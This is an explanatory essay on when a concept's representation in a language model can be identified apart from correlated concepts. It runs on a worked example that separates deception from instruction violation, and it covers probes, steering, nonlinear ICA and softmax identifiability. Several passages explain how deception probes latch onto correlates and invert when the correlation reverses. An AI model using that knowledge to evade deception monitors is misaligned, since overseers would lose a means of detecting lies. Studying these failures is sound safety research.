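# When a concept's representation can be identified apart from its correlates

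## What it means to identify a concept's representation

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The last layer's activations determine which token the model predicts next. Interpretability researchers study activations to find out what a model represents. Many work from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept such as language, sentiment or deception corresponds to a direction, or a small subspace, in the space of activations. If deception has such a direction, an operator could watch for deception by measuring how far each activation lies along it, or could try to make the model more honest by pushing activations the opposite way.

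A concept's representation is hard to identify because concepts often occur together. When a model deceives someone in a text, it often also breaks an instruction or gives an answer to which it assigns low probability. A direction that separates deceptive texts from honest ones may track any of these correlates, and a good score on more texts of the same kind will not reveal the mistake. A representation is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together leave only one answer. The theory of identifiability comes mostly from nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), in which researchers try to recover independent hidden sources from mixed signals, and from causal representation learning, which extends the problem to hidden variables that influence one another.

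### From concepts to activations

Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) and causal representation learning both treat data as generated by unobserved quantities, called latent variables. An unknown mixing function f turns the latent variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ) into the observation x = f(z). *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, in which f is invertible and the latent variables are statistically independent. Causal representation learning does not assume independence. For language, x would be the text, and the latent variables would be concepts such as topic, tone and whether the speaker is deceiving anyone.

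A language model then turns the text into an activation h = m(x) = m(f(z)), where m is the part of the network up to the chosen layer. Anyone with the weights can compute m, but nobody can write down f. For someone who looks only at activations, the composition of m and f acts as the mixing function, and finding a concept means undoing at least part of it.

*When Language Representations Interact*, a 2026 study of multilingual models, treats a concept as a variable that one could change while holding everything else fixed. If the concept has a linear representation, the difference in activations between two texts that differ only in that concept points in nearly the same direction for every such pair. English and French versions of a sentence are close to such a pair, but it is much harder to find a deceptive and an honest text that differ in nothing else.

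### Probes, steering vectors and AUROC

Without such pairs, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. A linear probe has a weight vector w and gives each text the score w·h. Logistic regression is one way to fit w to labelled examples. A cruder method needs no fitting and uses the difference-of-means direction as w. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes this method among its baselines for detecting deception. The method subtracts the average activation of the honest texts from that of the deceptive texts to get w, then places a threshold on the score.

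The common measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It needs no threshold, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses it to compare probes for errors across layers. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones, and at 0 it does so for every pair.

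Researchers can also use the same direction as a steering vector by adding it to the activations while the model writes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation as h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the direction scaled to length one, and α sets the strength. Unlike probing, steering tests whether the direction affects the model's output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a concept may be decodable from activations that the model does not rely on when it predicts.

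### An example with two concepts

Suppose activations have two dimensions. Deception adds (1, 0) to the activation and instruction violation adds (0, 2), so a text with both has the activation (1, 2) and a text with neither has (0, 0). In the training data, violation occurs in 90% of deceptive texts and in 10% of honest ones.

The deceptive texts have mean activation (1, 0.9 × 2) = (1, 1.8), and the honest texts have (0, 0.1 × 2) = (0, 0.2). The difference of means is w = (1, 1.6), which is 58 degrees from the true direction of deception and closer to the violation axis. Under w, deception adds 1 to a text's score and violation adds 3.2.

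The probe looks excellent on the training data, with an AUROC of 0.99. This is the probability that a randomly drawn deceptive text scores higher than a randomly drawn honest one. The deceptive text scores higher whenever it violates an instruction (probability 0.9), and also when neither text does (probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09).

The correlation would reverse if, for instance, an operator had told the model to lie, so that most lies complied with the instructions and most honest answers broke them. With violation in 10% of deceptive texts and 90% of honest ones, the means are (1, 0.2) and (0, 1.8), and their difference is (1, −1.6). Its dot product with w is 1 − 2.56 = −1.56, so the average honest text now scores higher than the average deceptive one. The AUROC falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, although the model and its directions have not changed.

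Balancing the training data fixes the probe. If violation occurs in half of each class, the means are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their difference is (1, 0). Any other rate also works, as long as it is the same in both classes.

Suppose instead that the correlation is perfect, so that every deceptive text violates an instruction and no honest text does. The only activations that occur are then (1, 2) and (0, 0), and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) all reach an AUROC of 1. Swapping the two concepts' directions, so that deception has (0, 2) and violation has (1, 0), would produce exactly the same data. No method can choose between these accounts from the data alone, and more data of the same kind will not help. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Position* that if sentiment and topic always change together, the recovered quantity is neither one separately.

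At 90%, the result is partly due to using the difference of means. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) considers the case where a single feature perfectly separates examples with a concept from those without it. A trained probe then also uses a correlate if and only if the correlate separates the examples closest to the boundary. Here the exceptions, obedient lies and disobedient truths, prevent that separation, so a logistic regression trained for long enough would converge to (1, 0). But if the activation is a noisy measure of deception, violation provides extra evidence about the label, and the classifier that makes the fewest errors gives it weight.

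Real activations show the same effect. Xenos and colleagues skewed the data for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, by taking about 90% of the examples from one of five topic clusters. A mean-difference vector, measured from the average of all the class means, then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. (In the toy example, w has a similarity of 0.85 with the violation axis, so the toy numbers are plausible.) The vector's steering score fell from 0.565 on balanced data to 0.306. Removing the topic direction by hand brought the score to 0.583. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) also found inversion in most of the published probes they tested with compliance reversed.

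High accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this on an image classifier. They trained a probe for a concept such as horses, then collected the pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses. They used those pictures as the positive examples for a new probe, whose training data contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, these new probes recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The figures may differ for text models, but the same reasoning applies.

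### Identifiability and its classes

The formal definition turns the question around. It asks which explanations could have produced the data, before anyone picks a method for choosing among them. Let θ stand for everything unknown about how the data arose, including the mixing function and the distribution of the latent variables, and let p_θ be the resulting distribution of observations. The model is identifiable if

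p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

Identification requires that different parameters θ always produce different data distributions p_θ. This condition concerns whole distributions, so it describes what could be determined from infinite data. It fails in the example with perfect correlation, because swapping the two directions changes θ but not p_θ.

Requiring θ = θ′ is nearly always too strict, because we can reorder the latent variables or change the units of one, then adjust the mixing function so that the model fits the data equally well. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2021) therefore replaces equality with a looser equivalence. A model is identifiable up to X if every model that fits the data perfectly agrees with the true one except for changes of type X. How useful a theorem is depends on which changes X allows. In the table, ẑ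 stands for the learned variables, d for deception and v for violation.

| Identifiable up to | Relation of ẑ to the true z | What may happen to d and v |
|---|---|---|
| An invertible linear map | ẑ = Lz, with L any invertible matrix | One learned variable may equal d + 3.2v |
| Invertible maps within blocks | Each block of ẑ is an invertible function of one block of z | In separate blocks, each comes back alone; in a shared block they may blend |
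| Permutation and scaling | ẑ = PDz, with P a reordering and D a rescaling | One learned variable is a multiple of d, another a multiple of v |

Linear identifiability loses no information. For example, if ẑ₁ = d + 3.2v and ẑ₂ = v, then d = ẑ₁ − 3.2ẑ₂. But recovering d this way requires knowing the coefficient 3.2, which linear identifiability does not provide. Any nonzero direction can be a row of some invertible matrix, so linear identifiability does not rule out any candidate for the direction of deception. The faulty w from the example is as compatible with it as (1, 0) is. Lachapelle and colleagues do not call a representation disentangled at this stage because L may still "mix up" the variables.

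Joshi and colleagues list affine recovery, meaning a linear map plus a shift, as the minimum for binary classification, because such a map keeps separable classes separable. They ask for recovery by blocks for steering and of individual variables for editing what a model knows. If deceptive and honest texts are separable, affine recovery preserves a direction that separates them, but a classifier still has to learn that direction from labelled texts. If deception is correlated with something else in those texts, the classifier learns a blend of the two. A detector that must keep working when that correlation changes needs a stronger guarantee or better data.

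Block identifiability is one way to define what it means to identify a concept's representation. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) defines it as recovering a group of variables up to an invertible function, so that the learned block holds "all and only information" about the true one. The word "only" matters here because, if deception is a block by itself, the learned block cannot mix in violation. If the two share a block, the guarantee allows any invertible blend of them, including nonlinear ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, consider block recovery weaker than recovering every variable separately, but often more realistic. It is also enough for someone who wants only one concept, provided that concept has a block to itself.

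Permutation-scaling identifiability separates each variable from the others, but it doesn't identify which one represents deception. That still requires labels, though even skewed labels are enough here. In the 90% example, the variable for deception ranks the training texts with an AUROC of 1, while the variable for violation reaches only 0.90. The labels are now used to choose from a short list of unblended variables instead of a continuum of directions.

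Terminology varies, so it helps to check which map each theorem allows. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) calls recovery up to order and scale "scale-permutation-identifiability" and contrasts it with the looser element-identifiability, which allows each variable its own invertible distortion. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), "affine-identifiability" means recovery up to order, shift and scale. This is far stricter than recovery up to an arbitrary affine map, and it implies both element- and block-identifiability.

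### Structural identifiability and run-to-run stability

All these classes concern structural identifiability, which compares a learned representation with the variables that generated the data. Papers also use "identifiable" in a weaker sense, to mean that independently trained copies of a method agree. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties separately. Let g and g′ be any two representations that minimise the training loss, and let u be the true latent variables. Statistical identifiability, or run-to-run stability, requires that some allowed transformation bring g′ within a distance ε of g, while structural identifiability requires that one bring g within ε of u.

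If every run recovers the truth up to reordering, the runs must also agree with each other up to reordering, so stability is necessary for identification. The two-concept example shows that it is not sufficient. Two laboratories that draw large samples from the skewed training distribution will both compute a difference of means close to (1, 1.6), so they will agree almost perfectly even though neither has found the direction of deception.

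Stability is a practical criterion because anyone can measure it by training twice. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) adopt it in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They note that structural recovery is impossible to evaluate without access to the true concepts. Nobody has that access with real text, so a claim of structural recovery has to rest on a theorem and on reasons to think the theorem's assumptions hold.

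Deception may not have a "true" latent variable, and Joshi and colleagues propose an account of identifiability that doesn't require one. On their account, identifiability concerns the distinctions that survive every variation an interpreter can observe or bring about, and two representations that behave alike under all those variations count as the same. This makes the problem less metaphysical, but it doesn't make separation any easier. If deception and violation always occur together in the available texts, there is still no distinction between them to recover.

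## Why fitting one dataset cannot separate a concept from its correlates

Even if deception and instruction violation vary independently, many different sets of underlying variables can usually explain the same unlabelled activations. Skewed labels can pick out the variable for deception only after some method has separated the variables. Early work on ICA tried to recover the variables from their statistical independence alone, which works when the mixing function is linear but fails when it can be any function.

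### Linear mixing and the Gaussian exception

In linear ICA the observations are x = As, where s holds independent latent variables and A is an unknown invertible matrix. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the classic result that the data determine A up to the order and scale of the variables, provided at most one of them is Gaussian. The central limit theorem suggests that a sum of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than its parts, so one can find the original variables by searching for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian.

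The case of two variables shows why Gaussians are an exception. Rescale the data so that the recovered variables have variance one and are uncorrelated. Apart from a sign flip, any remaining error is then a rotation by some angle θ:

y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, their joint log density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Writing ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the log densities of s₁ and s₂ (and assuming they are smooth), that derivative is

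∂² log p / ∂y₁∂y₂ = sin θ cos θ [ℓ₂″(s₂) − ℓ₁″(s₁)].

It vanishes everywhere only if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees or ℓ₁″ and ℓ₂″ equal the same constant. The first case only swaps the variables or flips their signs. The second makes both log densities quadratic, so both variables are Gaussian.

Two independent standard Gaussians have the joint density exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)/(2π), which depends only on the distance from the origin. After a rotation by 45 degrees, y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2 are therefore also independent standard Gaussians. If deception and violation were distributed this way, their sum and difference would fit the data just as well as the concepts themselves. If s₁ and s₂ are instead independent and uniform on the same interval centred at zero, their values fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. At the corner where y₁ is largest, y₂ has to be zero,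 so y₁ and y₂ are dependent and we can reject the rotation.

### The Darmois construction

There is little reason to expect text to be a linear function of its concepts. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. They published the journal version, now the standard reference, in 1999. One way to produce such solutions goes back to Darmois in 1952. For two observed variables x₁ and x₂, it works as follows:

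1. Replace x₁ with its rank in the population, u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace x₂ with its rank among observations that have the same x₁, u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). This is uniform for every value of x₁, so u₂ is independent of u₁.
3. If there are more variables, replace each with its rank given all the earlier ones.
4. Invert the whole map. The inverse is a mixing function that turns the independent variables u₁, u₂, … into exactly the observed data.

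These steps work for practically any continuous data. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the resulting components are independent even if the true latent variables were not. Starting from x₂ or transforming the data first gives different components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the result as an "absurd case" in which any observed variable could count as an independent component. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because we can transform each uᵢ to have any distribution we like.

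For an example, let deception d and violation v be matters of degree, independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Start the construction from their sum t = d + v, then use v as the second variable. When t is at most 1, the results are

u₁ = t²/2 and u₂ = v/t.

(When t is above 1, they are u₁ = 1 − (2 − t)²/2 and u₂ = (1 − d)/(2 − t).) The first component measures how much deception and violation there is in total, and the second rises with violation's share of it. A text with d = 0.2 and v = 0.6 has u₁ = 0.32 and u₂ = 0.75. Raising d to 0.4 while holding v fixed changes them to 0.50 and 0.60, so each component mixes the two concepts. Yet u₁ and u₂ are independent and uniform, as d and v are, and with a suitable mixing function they produce exactly the same activations. Linear ICA would have recovered d and v from a linear mixture, so the failure here comes entirely from allowing nonlinear mixing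 functions.

Another family of false solutions extends the Gaussian problem to other distributions. Gresele and colleagues describe a map that stretches each true variable until it is Gaussian, rotates the result, and undoes the stretching. The new variables have the same distribution as the true ones but are blends of them, and each rotation angle gives a different blend.

Both constructions treat the observations as independent draws from one distribution. They can fail for time series because the components must also be independent of one another across time lags. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this provides many more constraints.

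### Choosing a model without labels

By the late 2010s, many researchers were still trying to learn separate factors from unlabelled images. Most used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a few latent variables and then reconstruct it, and added a penalty meant to keep the variables independent. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) restated the impossibility result for these models. It proved that, for any two or more independent latent variables z with a density, infinitely many invertible maps f give f(z) the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. A model built on f(z) generates the same images as one built on z. A representation that separates the variables of one model therefore blends those of the other, and nobody can tell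 from the images which model is right.

The theorem leaves open whether real training methods happen to favour the right answer. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets. They knew the true factors, so they could score how well each model separated them. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, which often led a model with a poor setting to score higher than one with a good setting.

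Some of the models separated the factors well, but the experimenters found no reliable way to identify those models without labels. For example, neither reconstruction error nor the training objective was consistently related to the separation scores. Settings chosen for their score on one dataset also helped little on another. They matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials when the metric stayed the same and in 54.9% when the metric changed too, compared with 80.7% for the same dataset and metric with a new seed.

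These models are old and the images are simple, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. The problem of selection is more general, because a good fit to unlabelled data is not evidence that a model has separated its concepts.

### When the true factors are correlated

The datasets in that experiment had independent factors, which is the favourable case. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that correlation creates a further problem for models that assume independent latent variables. If such a model separated two correlated factors, it would generate every combination of them at the rate independence implies, including combinations that are rare in the data, so it would fit the data imperfectly. It can fit perfectly only if its variables blend the true ones. Linear ICA has a similar problem, because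 its recovered variables are uncorrelated and so cannot match two correlated concepts.

Träuble and colleagues tested this on images by introducing a correlation between one pair of factors at a time. They scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the learned variables. In one dataset, where the pair was an object's size and the viewing angle, the average score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. In two other datasets the rise was smaller, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. Under strong correlation, one learned variable typically followed the two factors as they rose together, and another captured departures from that pattern. Similarly, if most lies in a dataset break instructions, such a method may learn one variable for "lies that break instructions" and another for the exceptions.

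A small number of labels corrected much of the blending. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression from the two blended variables to the true factors reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15. But the regression used labels for both factors. Doing the same for deception would require knowing which correlate was involved and labelling that as well.

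### Restricting the mixing function

The impossibility theorems allow almost any mixing function. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorems do not account for the structure that real generative processes may have. If only certain mixing functions are possible, the false solutions may be ruled out.

Conformal maps, which preserve angles, are one such class. Near any point, a conformal map only rotates (or reflects) and uniformly rescales. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that if a conformal map mixes three or more independent latent variables, at most one of them Gaussian and all with reasonably smooth densities, the variables are identifiable up to order, sign, shift and a common scale. They proved the same for two variables with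 bounded ranges. Conformality is a strong assumption, because when there are as many observed dimensions as latent variables, and at least three, the only conformal maps are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, rescalings and inversions. The class is richer when there are more observed dimensions than latent variables, which is the case one would expect for activations.

Gresele and colleagues proposed a looser condition, called independent mechanism analysis. It allows each latent variable to stretch the observations by a different amount, but requires the effects of different variables to be perpendicular at every point:

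∂f/∂zᵢ · ∂f/∂zⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j.

Independent mechanism analysis assumes that each latent variable changes the observations in a direction perpendicular to the directions of the others. For example, when microphones record several people in a room whose positions were not arranged to suit one another, the speakers should affect the recordings in unrelated ways, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. The Darmois construction, which turns observed data into independent variables that need not be the true latent ones, violates this condition whenever the observed variables are dependent. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) also rules the construction out when observations have more dimensions than the latent variables.

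The perpendicularity condition excludes the known false solutions but still allows others. If the data look the same from every direction, polar coordinates provide a mixing function that satisfies the condition, and any rotation of that function also satisfies it. Buchholz and colleagues therefore proved only a local guarantee: no gradual deformation can turn the true mixing function into a false one while preserving the data and perpendicularity and changing nothing near the edge of the latent variables' range. Requiring the mixing function to preserve volume does not provide even this local guarantee.

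*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that perpendicular effects can identify each variable up to order and an invertible distortion of its own scale, even when the variables are correlated. The proof assumes that every combination of values is possible, however rare, and that the mixing function remains well behaved at the edges of the range, which rules out polar coordinates. A third condition limits how the effects of different candidate models may rotate relative to one another, so nobody can verify it by inspecting a single fitted model. Without the first condition, the result fails because one could call the observed variables the latent ones and attribute all their structure to correlation.

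This result is compatible with the older impossibility theorems because it excludes most of the mixing functions they allow, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to them. It may also help explain why VAEs sometimes worked. Standard VAEs implicitly push their variables' effects towards being perpendicular. When the experimenters removed this pressure but kept the penalty on dependence, one separation score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one image dataset and from 0.53 to 0.18 on another.

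Deception probably does not meet these conditions. In the toy example from the previous section, deception adds (1, 0) and violation adds (0, 2), which are perpendicular. If deception added (1, 1), a method that required perpendicular directions would return the wrong directions. Related concepts may well have directions that are not perpendicular. Angles also depend on the coordinates of the activation space, and stretching one axis can make perpendicular directions no longer perpendicular. The requirement on combinations is easier to work with, because a researcher can collect obedient lies and disobedient truths.

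### What a second dataset adds

Without such strong assumptions about geometry, we need data in which the distribution of the concepts changes while the mixing function stays the same. In the example with u₁ and u₂, suppose that high degrees of violation are more common in a second dataset, with density 2v instead of 1, while deception is still uniform and independent of violation. If we apply the formulas for u₁ and u₂ from the first dataset, the average of u₂ is 2/3 whenever d + v is at most 1, but it falls towards 1/2 as d + v approaches 2. So u₁ and u₂ are no longer independent, although d and v still are. This rules out u₁ and u₂ as a solution, because a solution has to give independent components in both datasets.

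One change is seldom enough to separate many concepts. If only the distribution of violation changes, a model can still mix two other concepts whose distributions stay the same, as before. Identifiability theorems therefore specify how much the data must vary and what may cause the variation. It can come from observed labels or contexts, called auxiliary variables, or from interventions that change a chosen concept. Other theorems rely on sparsity, for instance on pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts.

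## What next-token training already fixes about a model's representations

The false solutions in the previous section exist because almost any function could link the latent variables to the data. Someone studying a trained language model has more information, because they can observe the activations and the unknown is how concepts map to them. Training also restricts the activations, since the model must use a simple formula to compute the probability of every possible next token from them. Each next token works like a label for the text before it, and there are tens of thousands of possible labels.

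### Why equal predictions imply linear agreement

Language models usually end in a softmax layer. If h(x) is the final activation for a text x, and u(y) is a learned output vector for token y, the model assigns y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·u(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·u(y′)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked what two such models have in common if they give the same probabilities for every text. Let h′ and u′ belong to the second model, and let both activations have k dimensions.

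1. Divide the probability of token a by that of token b. The sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is h(x)·[u(a) − u(b)].
2. The two models give the same ratio, so h(x)·[u(a) − u(b)] = h′(x)·[u′(a) − u′(b)].
3. Repeat this for k pairs of tokens and collect the differences as the columns of two k × k matrices, U and U′. Then Uᵀh(x) = U′ᵀh′(x).
4. If U and U′ are invertible, h′(x) = (U′ᵀ)⁻¹Uᵀh(x). The activations of the two models therefore differ only by an invertible linear map A, which is the same for every text.

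Step 4 relies on a diversity condition: there must be at least k + 1 tokens whose output vectors differ in k independent directions. Language models meet it easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and activations with around a thousand dimensions, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

This rules out nonlinear distortions like the Darmois construction, at least between two models. The argument shows that representations from different training runs match up to a linear map, but it applies only to models that make identical predictions, and it doesn't involve concepts.

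The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer, just before the softmax. Earlier layers pass through further nonlinear steps, so two models can arrange them differently and still predict the same tokens. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a method that finds the linear maps under which two sets of activations correlate most. The last layers matched much better than the three earlier layers they tried. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a deception probe that reads a middle layer.

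The next-token loss still shapes earlier layers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tracked 12 lexical, syntactic and semantic concepts during Pythia-1B's training. From step 64 onward, the loss gradients concentrated more on a concept's subspace than on a control subspace in 90% of the measurements across layers and checkpoints. The loss is sensitive to these subspaces, but this doesn't show that it separates one concept from another.

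### Directions and angles

The linear map A can be any invertible matrix. If we replace h with Ah and u with (Aᵀ)⁻¹u, every product h·u stays the same, and so does every prediction. A probe with weights w on the first model has a counterpart with weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w on the second, which gives each text the same score. Linear probes can therefore decode the same concepts in both models. But angles and lengths can differ, and so can the results of any method that depends on them.

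In the example with two concepts, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.99 on the training data and 0.19 after the correlation reversed. If we divide the second coordinate of every activation by 4 and multiply the second coordinate of every output vector by 4, violation adds (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 2), and the difference of means becomes (1, 0.4). Deception now adds 1 to a text's score and violation adds only 0.2, so the AUROC is 1 on both datasets. The same method therefore fails on one model and succeeds on another that makes identical predictions. In practice, the architecture and the optimiser may favour some coordinates, but the predictions alone don't justify trusting those coordinates.

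This makes the linear representation hypothesis ambiguous. It can mean that a linear probe can decode a concept, that changing the concept always moves the activation in the same direction, or that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If we treat all linearly equivalent models as the same, a claim that two directions are perpendicular in the ordinary sense has no definite truth value.

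Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product as a way to define angles that suit concepts. Its starting point is causal separability. *When Language Representations Interact* calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. For two directions a and b in the space of output vectors, the inner product is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. If we change coordinates by a matrix B, then a and b become Ba and Bb, Σ becomes BΣBᵀ, and the Bs cancel. All linearly equivalent models therefore agree on these angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same idea as a choice of coordinates in which the ordinary dot product can be used.

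The further claim that causally separable concepts are perpendicular under this inner product requires an assumption about the vocabulary. If we score every token with the weights Σ⁻¹a and again with Σ⁻¹b, the covariance of the two scores is aᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹b = ⟨a, b⟩, so a and b are perpendicular exactly when their scores are uncorrelated across tokens. Causal separability does not guarantee this. Deception and violation are causally separable because a liar can obey an instruction or break it, yet words associated with lying may also tend to be associated with breaking rules. Even if the assumption holds, knowing the direction of violation only narrows the direction of deception to the space perpendicular to it.

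*When Language Representations Interact* tested the idea on 28 contrasts between languages in three models, using pairs of single-token words such as an English word and its translation. Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the remaining overlap tended to follow linguistic similarity. The pattern of overlap is more informative than the near-perpendicularity, which is weak evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, rescaling a high-dimensional space this way can produce it for unrelated reasons. The test would be difficult to repeat for deception, since words do not come in honest and deceptive versions.

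### Properties that all equivalent models share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the linear result to models that have different widths or fail the diversity condition. Some parts of an activation may then have no effect on predictions. For instance, if activations have three dimensions but the output vectors differ only within a plane, the component perpendicular to the plane can vary in any way, including nonlinearly. By the paper's theorem, two models make the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect predictions.

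*All or None* then examines which linear properties such models share. It defines concepts through questions appended to a text s, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents a question linearly if, along the directions that matter for the answer, the activation after the question is a linear function, plus a constant, of the activation after s alone. A linear probe on the activation for s can then reproduce the probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no". If the relevant directions lie in the part that affects predictions, either all equivalent models have this property or none do. Parallel differences, such as those between "easy" and "easiest" and between "lucky" and "luckiest", carry over between equivalent models only within that part.

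For deception, the question could be "Is the speaker deceiving anyone?" A probe of this kind would reproduce the model's answer. If the model outputs "yes" whenever a speaker breaks an instruction, every equivalent model does the same, because the answers are part of the predictions. All of them would share a linear representation of the wrong concept.

Marconato and colleagues also point out that real models may not satisfy the premise of equal predictions. A model with a fixed width may be unable to match the distribution of its training text, and a softmax gives every sequence some probability, even one that never occurs. Researchers see parallel structure in real models, which equal predictions alone would not guarantee, so something else in training, perhaps the architecture or the optimiser, must favour it.

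### Models with nearly equal predictions

Independently trained models make similar predictions at best, not identical ones. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, averaged under one model's distribution. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map approximately relates their activations.

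Their construction starts with output vectors of equal length that point in different directions, and activations that each lie closest to one token's vector. A second model has the same output vectors, but shuffled among the tokens. Each activation moves with its top token's vector and keeps the same angle to it, but has different neighbours. As the output vectors get longer, both models give nearly all the probability to the same top token, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The activations do not change as the vectors lengthen, and no linear map relates one model's activations to the other's.

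The proof of linear identifiability fails when two models' predictions match only approximately, because it uses the log-probabilities of all tokens, including very unlikely ones. Changing a token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion shifts its log-probability by 6.9 but adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that two models have linearly related activations.

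It is unclear how often this happens in language models. The most extreme version assumes that each input has only one correct label, whereas many texts have several plausible next tokens. Nielsen and colleagues found dissimilar representations among image classifiers that performed similarly well on CIFAR-10. They also proved that activations must be similar if the models are close under a stricter distance, which accounts for how log-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs. In their simulations, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar activations. Roeder and colleagues also found more linear similarity with larger models and more data, so scale may help.

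### When activations are linear in the true variables

The same argument can relate a model to the true latent variables, as well as to other models, if the true label probabilities have the same form as the model's. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that the label probabilities are the softmax of Wz, where z holds the true latent variables and W is a fixed matrix. They also assume that the input determines z and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Let r be the number of independent directions in z that affect the relative probabilities of the labels.

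If the activation has at least r dimensions, every optimal model has

h = Az + ν(z),

where A is a matrix and ν(z) is a part of the activation that does not affect predictions. The proof uses the same log-ratios as before, with the true distribution in place of the second model. If the activation has fewer than r dimensions, the optimum is generically nonlinear. A linear encoder of that size has to ignore some directions in z along which the true probabilities still change. A nonlinear encoder can respond to some of those changes, so it achieves a lower loss.

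Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold in a simulation with r = 8. They trained linear encoders and small neural networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 output dimensions, on three distributions of the latent variables and with ten random seeds each. Below 8 dimensions, the neural networks came closer to the true probabilities than the linear encoders did in every setting. At 8 and 10, both matched them almost exactly.

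The simulation was designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so it can't show which side of the threshold language models are on. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so r could be much larger than the width of its activations. In that case, the representations of two models with equal predictions would still match up to a linear map. But the match would not be evidence of structural identifiability, because both models could distort the concepts in the same nonlinear way.

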